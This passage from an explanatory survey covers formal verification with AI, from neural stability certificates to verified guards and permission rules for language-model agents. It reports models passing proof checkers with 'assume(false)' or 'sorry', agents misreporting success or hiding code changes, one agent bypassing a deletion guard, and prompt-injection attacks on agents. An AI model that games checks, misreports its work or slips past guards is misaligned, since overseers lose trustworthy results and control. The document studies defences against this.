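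In a smaller project, a verifier proved 49,280 separate claims about a body of security software, but the proofs missed several critical defects. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the software, 77,700 lines of Ada/SPARK that a coding agent wrote under human supervision. It includes code for TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. Supervision cost between a twentieth and a fortieth as much as verification by hand.

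### Proving something easier

A model that cannot prove a statement may still pass the checker by changing the problem. If asked to prove that 0 + n = n for every n, it could prove only that 0 + 0 = 0, or add 0 + n = n as an axiom. It could also leave a gap in the proof with a command such as "sorry" in Lean, which lets a user postpone part of a proof, or "assume" in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. After "assume(false)", Verus will accept any claim, because everything follows from a false assumption.

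Models do use these shortcuts. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Tobias Philipp (2026) mentions that the model in one research system, AlphaVerus, learned to pass the verifier with "assume(false)". In another, AutoVerus, 12% of the candidate proofs failed a safety filter. Philipp also cites an industrial report of a coding agent that added an assumption to make failing proofs pass and then reported success. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded whenever the verifier accepts a proof is also rewarded for shortcuts that pass.

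The remedy is to settle the statement before the search starts, keep the model from editing it, and check what the finished proof relies on. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that "sorry" uses to fill a gap in a proof. These steps don't catch a statement that was wrong from the start. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two bugs in the verified cryptography library libcrux, both in its mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. It reported a third in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. The reports were part of a public dispute with the company CE Labs over the library.

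A model may also write the description of the program that the proof is about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model describe a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a proof covers only the description. If the model has misread the code, the proof can be valid while the code is wrong. Proofs about compiled programs, such as those for Signal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries, don't rely on a model's description of the code.

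### When the checker is wrong

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says users need to trust only its small kernel, which checks finished proofs. The bug that once made Lean accept a bogus proof shows why a single checker may not be enough. Developers have therefore written independent kernels in several programming languages, and anyone can submit another. A false proof that relies on a bug in one kernel is likely to fail in the others, which reveals the bug.

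Many program verifiers have no such kernel. Verus translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to z3, a widely used SMT solver. Each formula describes a way for the program to violate its specification, so Verus accepts the program if z3 reports that none of the formulas has a solution. Anyone can check a solution that a solver finds, but Philipp points out that there is nothing to inspect when the solver reports that none exists.

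Such reports can be wrong. Philipp asked z3 for a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but every version of z3 that Philipp tried reported that no such set exists. Kleppmann's argument relies on a small, verified checker, so it doesn't cover verifiers that accept a solver's answer without checking it.

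Solvers can instead produce certificates, as in Gokavarapu's design for network verifiers. Philipp illustrates one common format with four clauses about two variables:

- A or B
- A or not B
- not A or B
- not A or not B

No choice of true and false satisfies all four clauses, and the certificate proves this in two steps. First, it adds the new clause "A", which follows from "A or B" and "A or not B". If A were false, "A or B" would make B true, and "A or not B" would then fail. Second, it derives a contradiction from "A" and the other two clauses. Since A is true, "not A or B" makes B true, and "not A or not B" then fails. Each step lists the clauses it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them and can be a short program.

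Even short programs have bugs. A checker called lrat-check accepted a contradiction without justification, so it confirmed that "A or B" and "not A or B" have no common solution, although making B true satisfies both. The related checker drat-trim read the number 010 as 8, because some programming languages treat numbers with a leading zero as base eight. It therefore confused variable 10 with variable 8 and accepted another false proof.

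A certificate can also be valid for the wrong problem. A new solver called Sundance ignored the commands that add and later withdraw temporary assumptions, so it treated withdrawn assumptions as if they still applied. It correctly proved that all the assumptions together, including the withdrawn ones, were contradictory, and Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof. The checker must therefore read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

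### Checkers that AI agents wrote

Philipp's own system accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker has approved its certificate. AI agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications but did not read the code. For most certificate formats, the agents built two checkers. They proved one correct in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used to verify seL4, and the other, which is much faster, in Verus. Certificates about floating-point numbers and fixed-length bit strings have only one checker.

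The fast checkers were supposed to remove the need to trust solvers, but Verus, which verified them, relies on the solver z3. The agents modified z3 to write certificates, then checked every answer it gave while Verus was verifying the fast checkers and 17 small example programs. All 3,726 queries passed. Both checkers accepted 3,710, and the other 16 went to the single checker for bits and floating-point numbers. The Isabelle checkers depend on neither Verus nor z3, so the argument isn't circular. Checking took about as long as the original verification, roughly 22 minutes on a laptop. Philipp warns that this result doesn't predict how the system would do on other people's programs, since the agents designed the certificate format for these ones.

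The agents' own tests did not reliably show whether their work was correct. Separate agents conducted six reviews of the specification for a component that compares each query with the program it came from. Four of the reviews found serious errors, although the component had reported complete success each time. In the last of these four, the reviewer built an input that two parts of the system read differently, which let a false proof pass both.

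Philipp then planted defects in the system to see which ones it would accept:

| Planted defect | Tried | Accepted at first | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | None found |
| Query that doesn't match the program | 39 | 0 | The comparison worked, but no rule required anyone to run it. |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | Agents could edit the files with shell commands. |
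| Hidden command to skip a proof | 4 | 2 | The scanner ignored some types of file and missed commands split over two lines. |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | No tool looked for such tests. |
| Altered code for printing the verdict | 3 | 3 | The proof did not cover the printed message. |

The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. All six weaknesses, including two in the scanner, were in the unverified tools and rules around the checkers, which the same agents had written. The altered printing code is the most worrying, because it could display "VERIFIED" after the checker had rejected a proof. Philipp repaired all six, and the system then stopped every planted defect, though a new variant might still get past it.

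Some of the agents misbehaved without any planted defect. Philipp had first told agents to attack the system, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. One had already changed the code that prints the verdict, but reported that it had created nothing. Another agent was cleaning up after the tests when a guard blocked a deletion, so it tried a different command that the guard did not cover. All the guards run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could disable them. Philipp leaves moving the guards out of the agents' reach for later work.

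Certificates also can't correct mistakes made before the solver receives its query. The version of Verus that Philipp used has three known bugs in how it handles Rust programs, each of which lets someone prove a false claim. In each case, Verus sends z3 a formula that really has no solution, so the certificate is valid even though the claim is false. Specifications can have gaps too. The certificate checker's specification requires only that any certificate the checker accepts is correct, so a checker that secretly rejected some good certificates would satisfy it. Only someone reading the specification would notice this gap. AI reviewers may miss the same things as the authors, since nearly all of them run the same model.

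### No network in the finished program

The programs these projects verified (Signal's library, the zlib code in Linux and Philipp's checkers) contain no trained network, and the models that wrote the proofs are not used to run them. This suits Dougherty's proposal for AI-written code and shows that an unverified network can help build a verified system.

Using a model to find proofs doesn't help when the system being verified still needs a neural network to run. A language model could write the proof that the car in Daggitt and colleagues' example stays on the road, and a checker could confirm it, but the proof would still depend on the steering network having the property ψ. The language model cannot give the network that property if training did not. Unless engineers can replace the network with ordinary code, the proof of the whole system has to account for what the network does.

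## Networks that supply invariants and stability functions

Unlike a language model that only writes a proof, a trained network can be part of the finished proof, as the invariant or other function on which the argument depends. The proof must then show that this particular function has the right properties, even if the system being verified contains no network.

In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) calls such arguments neural proofs. Each combines a trained network with a proof rule, a theorem that the system behaves as required if a function with certain properties exists.

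### Rules about a single step

Suppose a system in state x moves to state g(x) at the next step. Nobody can simulate it forever, but three kinds of function make it possible to prove how it behaves over all steps by checking a condition on a single step.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen resting state. V must be 0 at the resting state, and at every other state x it must satisfy

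V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x).

Engineers have traditionally built such functions by hand from a system's energy, which friction reduces. They often require V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, so V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and V approaches 0.

A barrier function h proves safety. It must be at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and it must satisfy

if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0.

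The system then never enters the unsafe states, because "h(x) ≥ 0" is an invariant, like the one in Hoare's division program. For a machine that moves continuously, the last condition becomes a requirement that h's rate of change be at least −αh(x) for some positive α, so h cannot fall any further when it reaches 0. A safe system need not be stable. If g(x) = −x, a system that starts at 1 jumps between 1 and −1 forever, but h(x) = 1 − |x| proves that it never moves further from 0.

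A ranking function proves that a program terminates. Its values are whole numbers of at least 0, and as long as the program is running it must satisfy

V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) − 1.

A whole number can't keep falling forever without going below 0, so the program must stop. In Hoare's program, the remainder r is a ranking function if y is at least 1. If y is 0, r never falls, so the condition fails, correctly, since the loop runs forever. Abate also describes rules for programs that make random choices, where a suitable function need only fall on average.

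### One counterexample and one adjustment

Consider the system x(t+1) = −0.9x(t), which goes from 1 to −0.9, then to 0.81, and so on. Let the candidate Lyapunov function be a network with two ReLU units:

V(x) = ReLU(x) + c ReLU(−x).

V is 0 at x = 0 and positive elsewhere if c is positive, so it only remains to check that V falls from one state to the next. The training error at each of a few sample states is ReLU(V(next state) − V(x) + 0.05), which is 0 if V falls by at least 0.05.

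Suppose c starts at 1.2 and the samples are −1 and −2. V falls from 1.2 to 0.9 for the first sample and from 2.4 to 1.8 for the second, so the error is 0 and training stops. A verifier then checks all states and finds a counterexample at x = 1. The next state is −0.9, so V rises from 1 to 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08.

The training program adds x = 1 to its samples and starts again. The error there is 0.13, and its slope with respect to c is 0.9. With a step size of 1/6, one adjustment lowers c by 0.15 to 1.05, and the error is then 0 at all three samples.

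The new candidate also passes the check on all states. If x is positive, V goes from x to 1.05 × 0.9x = 0.945x. If x is negative, V goes from 1.05|x| to 0.9|x|. V therefore shrinks by at least 5.5% at every step, which proves stability. After 100 steps, less than 0.4% of it is left. The same network supplies a barrier function, 1.05 − V(x), which proves that a system starting between −1 and 1 never reaches 2 or −2.

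Researchers call this procedure, in which a learner and a verifier take turns, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It can't certify a false claim if the verifier is sound. For example, no value of c works for the unstable system x(t+1) = −1.1x(t), because the sample 1 requires c to be below 0.91 and the sample −1 requires it to be above 1.1. But a training failure on a more complicated system doesn't prove that the system is unstable, because a larger network might have succeeded.

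*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) uses such a loop to train a controller and its Lyapunov function together. Sum-of-squares programming, an older method, also finds certificates automatically, but unlike the neural approach, it generally requires the system's equations and the certificate to be polynomials.

Many systems are stable only near the resting state. For example, x(t+1) = x(t)² goes to 0 from a start of 0.9 but grows without limit from 1.1. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to prove stability for such a region with the verifier that won the 2026 competition, which accepts only a box of inputs. For every x in the box, the verifier must prove that either the stability function V(x) is at least some threshold ρ, or V shrinks by at least the fraction κ and the next state is still in the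 box. For the example, V(x) = |x|, ρ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1 work on the box from −2 to 2, since x² is at most 0.9|x| whenever |x| is below 0.9. The proof covers all starts closer to 0 than 0.9, slightly short of the true limit of 1.

For machines that move continuously, Li and colleagues leave out a small neighbourhood of the resting state, because it is harder to design a smooth network that is certain to be positive all around that state. This weakens the theorem, which shows that the machine gets close to the resting state and stays close, but not that it settles there.

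### Replacing the equations

A network can also replace the system's equations. In *Neural Abstractions* (2022), Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe trained a ReLU network N to approximate a function f that gives a system's rate of change. A solver then had to prove that N(x) is within ε of f(x) for every x in a region. If it succeeds, every path of the original system is also a possible path of a simpler one, whose rate of change is N(x) plus an arbitrary error of up to ε. So if no path of the simpler system reaches a dangerous state, no path of the original does either. The reverse doesn't hold, because the added error may allow dangerous paths that the original system never takes.

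For example, the ten-unit network g from the section on universal approximation stays within 0.0025 of x² for x between 0 and 1, so it can replace a rate of change of x² in that range if ε is 0.0025. The network is a straight line on each of its ten intervals, which makes it much easier to analyse than a curve.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on six systems, using networks with 10 to 28 hidden units, and compared it with an established tool called Flow\*. The method was slower on two of them, taking 215 seconds to Flow\*'s 1.3 on a jet engine model and 219 seconds to Flow\*'s 62 on a steam governor. But it also verified the other four, which Flow\* could not, including two whose equations become infinitely steep at some point. The systems had few variables, and the proofs covered at most two units of time. A barrier function has no such time limit, because its condition applies to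 every step.

### Proving that a buffer fills up

Computer chips have been the most successful application so far. Model checking methods automatically decide whether every possible run of a design meets a requirement about its behaviour over time. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues used trained ranking functions for model checking in *Neural Model Checking* (2024).

One example is a controller that fills a buffer with seven packets, empties it and starts again. The buffer must become full again and again. The ranking function is 14 just after the buffer has been full, falls by 1 at each tick of the clock to 8 when the buffer is empty, and reaches 1 when it is full again. If the buffer never became full again, the function's value would have to fall forever, which is impossible.

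For each design, the researchers simulated random runs and trained a network with two hidden layers of 8 and 5 units. They converted the network to whole-number arithmetic, and an SMT solver checked the converted network for every state of the design. The proof uses exactly the version that the solver checked, so it avoids the rounding problem that affects other network verifiers.

The test had 194 tasks based on ten designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The neural method solved 180, the better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57, respectively. The neural method failed on all ten tasks for a VGA display controller because training never brought the error to 0, while the better commercial tool solved all ten. On a simple data transmitter, the neural method needed a few minutes for tasks that the other tools finished in under a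 second. Only four of the 194 tasks required retraining after a counterexample, since the random runs covered most unusual cases.

In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues used one network as both invariant and ranking function. Its value must be at most a threshold κ at the start, and must fall as a ranking function must from any state where it is at most κ. States with higher values can then be ignored, because the system never reaches them. Suppose Hoare's program starts with r at most 100 and y at least 1. A function that equals r if y is at least 1, and 101 if y is 0, meets both conditions with κ = 100. It excludes the states where y is 0, in which the loop would run forever.

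They also replaced ordinary training with a constraint solver, which starts with a linear function and adds hidden units only if no linear function fits the samples. The new test had 634 tasks:

| Requirement | Tasks | Neural method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something bad never happens | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Something good eventually happens | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
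| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |
| Total | 634 | 554 | 540 | 435 | 380 |

The neural method is only slightly ahead of nuXmv overall, but it is often much faster on the harder tasks. On tasks that combine both kinds of requirement, it was at least 10,000 times as fast as the best competitor in 27% of cases, and in 18% it was the only tool to finish. However, it solved none of the 16 "something good" tasks for one design, although the 2024 version had solved 15 of them. For another design, it solved only 4 of 20 safety tasks, while the conventional tools solved all 20.

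Linear functions, with no hidden units, were enough for 48% of the tasks. The researchers wrote the added tasks themselves, using textbook designs, and warn that the results may not carry over to industrial chips.

Some work uses language models to propose such objects. In *NeuroAbs* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, uses eight examples to simplify statements in a chip design. The solver z3 checks that each simplified statement still allows everything the original allows, so a proof about the simplified design also holds for the original. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) uses language models to generate ranking functions.

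### Three million regions

Checking a neural certificate means proving a property of a network, often combined with a controller and the system's equations, so it has all the difficulties of network verification. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues describe this check as the main bottleneck in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). Their systems change continuously over time, so the verifier must bound the network's slope as well as its output. They extended the linear bounds that network verifiers use to cover slopes, and split the state space into smaller regions wherever the bounds were too loose.

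The new method took 1.66 seconds on one network with two hidden layers of 64 units, while dReal, a solver that researchers often use for such checks, took 635 seconds. On two other problems, dReal ran out of time. But the new method took 36 minutes on another network of the same size and examined more than 3 million regions, compared with 1,432 for the first. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the system, not only on the size of the network.

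Much of the difficulty comes from the number of variables. A drone's motion takes twelve variables to describe (position, orientation and their rates of change), so a grid with ten steps per variable would have a trillion cells. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work by using bounds that take more effort per cell but rule out far more cells at once. Its proofs allow a small chosen error and leave out part of the overall region.

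Training a candidate is much easier than checking it, and some published neural certificates have only been tested on sample states, which makes them conjectures. Suppose a system has three variables, each between 0 and 1, and the condition fails only inside a cube with sides of 0.02. Ten thousand random samples would miss the cube 92% of the time. If V rises there by as much as it falls elsewhere, the system could pass through the cube again and again without settling.

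### Stability of the wrong system

A checked certificate proves a property of the model's equations. For example, V with c = 1.05 proves that x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) is stable. If the real machine multiplies by −0.96 instead, V rises from 1 to 1.008 and the proof no longer applies. The machine still settles in that case, but it wouldn't if it multiplied by −1.1.

Engineers can reduce this risk by proving the condition for a range of models. The same V falls for every multiplier between −0.95 and 0, even if the multiplier changes at each step, because 1.05 × 0.95 is less than 1. Li and colleagues give a general version for systems with limited disturbances. Engineers still have to show that the real machine stays within the limits.

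The steering example shows how such limits enter a proof. Daggitt and colleagues assume that the wind changes by at most 1 per step and that each reading of the car's position is wrong by at most 0.25. Their contract ψ applies whenever the last two readings are within 3.25 of the centre of the road. It requires the network's output to be within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the current one. If we put this into the equations of motion, the car's position and speed cancel out, and the next position depends on only four quantities:

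- twice the error in the current reading, at most 0.5
- the error in the previous reading, at most 0.25
- the network's deviation from the formula, less than 1.25
- the change in the wind, at most 1

These add up to less than 3. A car less than 3 from the centre therefore has readings within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the next step, and the same argument covers every later step. People found this invariant without a network. If the wind can change by 2 in one step, the sum is 4, so the readings may fall outside the range that ψ covers, and the proof fails no matter how carefully the network was verified.

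## Unverified networks behind a verified guard

The proof about the car in a crosswind needs a steering network with the property ψ, so somebody has to verify the network. Engineers can avoid this by putting a guard between the network and the machine. If the network proposes an action that fails the guard's safety condition, a simple fallback controller chooses the action instead. The theorem about the whole system then has this form:

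for every function N that the network might compute, the guarded system never enters an unsafe state.

"Every function" includes networks that learned nothing useful and networks that an attacker has altered. Putting a network behind a verified guard requires fewer assumptions about it than any other way of running one inside a verified system.

### Four facts that don't mention the network

Let x be the state of the system and next(x, a) the state that follows if the system takes action a. The designer supplies a safety condition C(x, a), a fallback controller F and a set of states I. At each step the guarded system takes the action N(x) if C(x, N(x)) holds, and F(x) if it doesn't or if the network fails to answer in time. The designer then has to prove four facts:

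- Every starting state is in I.
- No unsafe state is in I.
- If x is in I and C(x, a) holds, then next(x, a) is in I.
- If x is in I, then C(x, F(x)) holds.

Being in I is then an invariant, as h(x) ≥ 0 is for a barrier function. Whenever the system is in I, its next action meets the condition C, because it is either the network's proposal, which the guard has checked, or the fallback's choice, which always meets C. The system therefore stays in I and never reaches an unsafe state.

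N doesn't appear in any of the four facts. The argument doesn't require N to be a fixed function, so the network can make random choices or keep learning while it runs.

The guard can reject a bad action, much as a proof checker rejects a bad proof, but it also needs a fallback because a moving car, unlike a proof checker, can't wait for a better proposal. The guard must step in while the fallback still works. If it blocked only actions that cause a crash within the next half second, it could let a car get so close to a wall that no action would prevent a crash.

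### Deriving 54.35 metres

Suppose a car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at speed v, with d metres to go. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the guard decides every 0.5 seconds. A state is unsafe if the car has reached the obstacle and is still moving. The fallback is full braking.

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from speed v stops after v²/(2 × 5) metres, so let I contain the states in which d is at least v²/10. At 20 m/s that is 40 metres. To allow full acceleration the guard needs more room, because it can't change its decision for half a second. In that time the car

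- covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres, and
- reaches a speed of 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s, from which it needs 21²/10 = 44.1 metres to stop.

These distances add up to 54.35 metres. If the obstacle is at least that far away, the car will still be in I at the next decision. If it is any closer, full acceleration would take the car out of I, so the guard refuses. The same calculation for any acceleration a gives the safety condition

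d ≥ 0.5v + 0.125a + (v + 0.5a)²/10.

(If the car would stop within the half second, it only needs enough room to do so.) For a = 0 and v = 20, the condition requires 50 metres. For full braking, a = −5, the right-hand side simplifies to v²/10, the bound that defines I. The fallback therefore meets the condition everywhere in I, as the fourth fact requires.

The derivation uses the car's brakes, its engine and the guard's timing, but nothing about the network. Take a network that requests full acceleration every time, starting 100 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s:

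| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to accelerate (m) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 54.35 | Accelerate |
| 0.5 | 89.75 | 21 | 59.15 | Accelerate |
| 1 | 79 | 22 | 64.15 | Accelerate |
| 1.5 | 67.75 | 23 | 69.35 | Brake |
| 2 | 56.875 | 20.5 | 56.725 | Accelerate |
| 2.5 | 46.375 | 21.5 | 61.625 | Brake |

From then on the guard brakes at every step, and the car stops 15 centimetres from the obstacle. The network still outputs acceleration commands, but the guard overrides each one. The theorem holds, although the ride is very uncomfortable for the passengers.

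*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a condition of this kind for cruise control, where d is the distance to a car ahead driving at constant speed and v is the speed at which the gap closes. With the same numbers, the condition also gives 54.35 metres.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the general design in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha's Simplex architecture has two controllers, as Foo explains in slides on the paper. The high-performance controller may contain parts that are hard to verify, and Foo gives neural networks as an example. The high-assurance controller is simple, and takes over if the high-performance controller is about to put the machine in a state it can't recover from.

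Switching at the boundary of the permitted states is too late, just as a driver who brakes right in front of a wall will still hit it. Sha therefore used a Lyapunov function of the simple controller to find a smaller region inside that boundary, which serves as I. Once the machine is in this region, the simple controller will keep it there and bring it back to its resting state.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast sorting program that nobody can verify runs beside Bubble Sort, which is slow but verified. Another verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. It then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. Sha calls this system provably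 correct "for all possible new sorting components", including a person who sorts by hand.

It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but often nobody can tell whether a command to an aircraft's controls is the right one. Sha's guard therefore checks only whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can handle. If so, it allows the command.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and finely tuned, and should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. The secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years, so the evidence for this fallback is long experience rather than a proof.

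Sha says engineers must also verify, besides the fallback itself, that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the guard or the fallback and that both run on time. The guards in Philipp's system of AI-written proof checkers lacked this protection.

### Shields for programs that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. It normally has to try a bad action to find out that it is bad, which is a problem if the action crashes a car. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a guard, called a shield, around the learner from the start.

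They also compute the guard automatically, from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The algorithm treats the problem as a game against an environment that makes the worst moves the model allows. It finds the set I of all states from which the system can avoid a violation forever. The guard then permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a state in I.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it may therefore add 6 litres before it can close, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

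Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible given its model. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

In a driving simulation, a small neural network learned to steer a car around a block. The car was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the learner's score. These were small simulated problems with few safety-relevant details. A shield that corrects unsafe actions also has to stay on after training, because the learner may keep choosing them and rely on the correction.

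### Checking the network in advance

Teuber and colleagues do the guard's checking before the network goes into service. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, which describes which actions a controller may safely take in each state. Someone must already have proved the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control continuously moving machines. For cruise control, the envelope always allows full braking, and other accelerations if there is enough room.

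From this proof VerSAILLE derives a claim about the network alone:

for every x in I, C(x, N(x)) holds.

If a network verifier proves the claim, the system doesn't need a guard, because the guard would never have to intervene. Teuber and colleagues prove that the envelope's safety theorem, which has no time limit, then applies to the network. The claim is a contract like ψ in the steering example, and without a guard the theorem covers only networks that satisfy it.

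The braking condition contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A companion method, Mosaic, encloses the curves between straight lines, splits the claim into parts that an ordinary verifier can handle, and checks every apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For a collision-avoidance problem, Mosaic produced about 19,000 parts, while simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

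That problem involved eight networks, each with 270 ReLU units, that advise pilots to climb or descend. The previous advice determines which network is in use. Teuber and colleagues considered an approaching aircraft in level flight and asked whether the advice could cause a near-collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six had thousands of regions of counterexamples. In one case, a pilot who had been climbing on the system's advice was told to descend fast instead, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

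The two proofs don't cover the "clear of conflict" message. Even these two networks had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. Tests can easily miss such failures. Teuber and colleagues trained another network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

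Verifying a network in advance means that no fallback has to take over in mid-flight, but it works only if the network is safe. Size is also a constraint, since 270 units is near the limit for verifying properties that cover the whole input range. A guard that runs alongside the network doesn't depend on the network's size, so it is an option for language models, which nobody can verify.

### Permission rules for language-model agents

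A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to send a message or refund an order. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. Several groups have therefore put verified rules between the agent and its tools. The fallback is usually simple, because the guard can block the call.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes such rules in Lean. A call goes through only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds and no prohibition applies. Missing or malformed data also leads to a refusal. The researchers proved that, for every possible history of events, the program's decision matches a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. The model therefore can't cause a change that the rules forbid, provided that every consequential call passes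 through the guard and the guard's information about the outside world is correct.

Rules in these systems can refer to more than the name of a tool:

- **The current state.** An agent may change an order only if it belongs to the customer who has logged in.
- **Single arguments.** *ToolFence* (2026) points out that permission to use a tool such as send_money still leaves the model free to choose any recipient. Its rules can require a sensitive value to come from a particular field in the result of an earlier call.
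- **Earlier events.** LeanGuard's rules can require that something happened in the preceding step, that it happened at some point, or that it has stayed true since a certain event. One rule demands that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange.
- **The path of the data.** Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, record how data flows from one step to the next in a graph, which an SMT solver checks against the policy before any action that has an effect.
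- **Permissions that run out.** Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, count how often the agent has used each permission.

In Agenra's main example, an agent should send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The rules require the text to come from a program that removes the private fields and the address to come from a designated directory, and they allow only one attempt. A second attempt fails even if the first message never arrived, because the guard can't reliably determine whether it did.

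When each permission can be used only once, broadening one can block a legitimate task. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the guard uses up the first permission on its list that fits. The first covers B and the second covers A. An administrator then extends the first to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, this uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The change also lets the agent delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes and tried it on 51 of them. It approved all 21 that kept every required task working and none of the 30 that didn't. Safety needs a separate check, because raising the limit on sending the report also keeps every task working but allows a second message.

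Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five small and medium-sized Qwen models in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms. The unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, while the guarded agents carried out none. Unguarded agents completed 72.7% of their tasks. Guarded agents completed 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance, and 68.9% when it didn't.

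In a second benchmark, attackers tried to take over the agents by prompt injection. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents could read data but not change it, so they failed most tasks that required a change. Such a strict policy makes the protection look better than it would be in normal use. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%.

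### Who writes the rules?

Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft their 45 customer-service rules in 583 lines of Lean, then corrected the result by hand. Others automate more of this work. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts the policy and the solver z3 searches it for gaps and conflicts. Records of harmless tasks show which rules are too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar loop of drafting and checking. Ordinary software rejects drafts that contradict themselves or have no effect, but another language model judges whether a rule means the same as the original instruction.

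That judgement is the weak point, because if it is wrong, the specification is wrong and the guard will enforce it exactly. Agenra's first policy for the report required only that the text be public, not that it come from the program that removes private fields. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls that agents had made during their tests, this policy let through five messages whose text came from somewhere else. They added the missing rule, which stopped all five.

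Learned components can also enter the trusted base in less obvious ways. In LeanGuard's customer-service tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and decided whether the customer had agreed. The theorem doesn't cover the model's mistakes, which could produce false evidence of consent.

### If the road is wet

A guard's proof relies on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Suppose that on a wet road the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The guard still allows full acceleration 54.35 metres from the obstacle. Half a second later the car is travelling at 21 m/s with 44.1 metres left, but it needs about 55 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

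Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for some model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because nobody can judge an action whose safety depends on the environment without knowing something about that environment. The model can be rough as long as it is conservative. If the guard assumes braking of 4 m/s², it requires about 65.4 metres, and the theorem then holds on both dry and wet roads. If distance readings may be wrong by up to 2 metres, the guard can subtract 2 from each. But when a network estimates the distance from camera images, nobody may know how large its errors can be.

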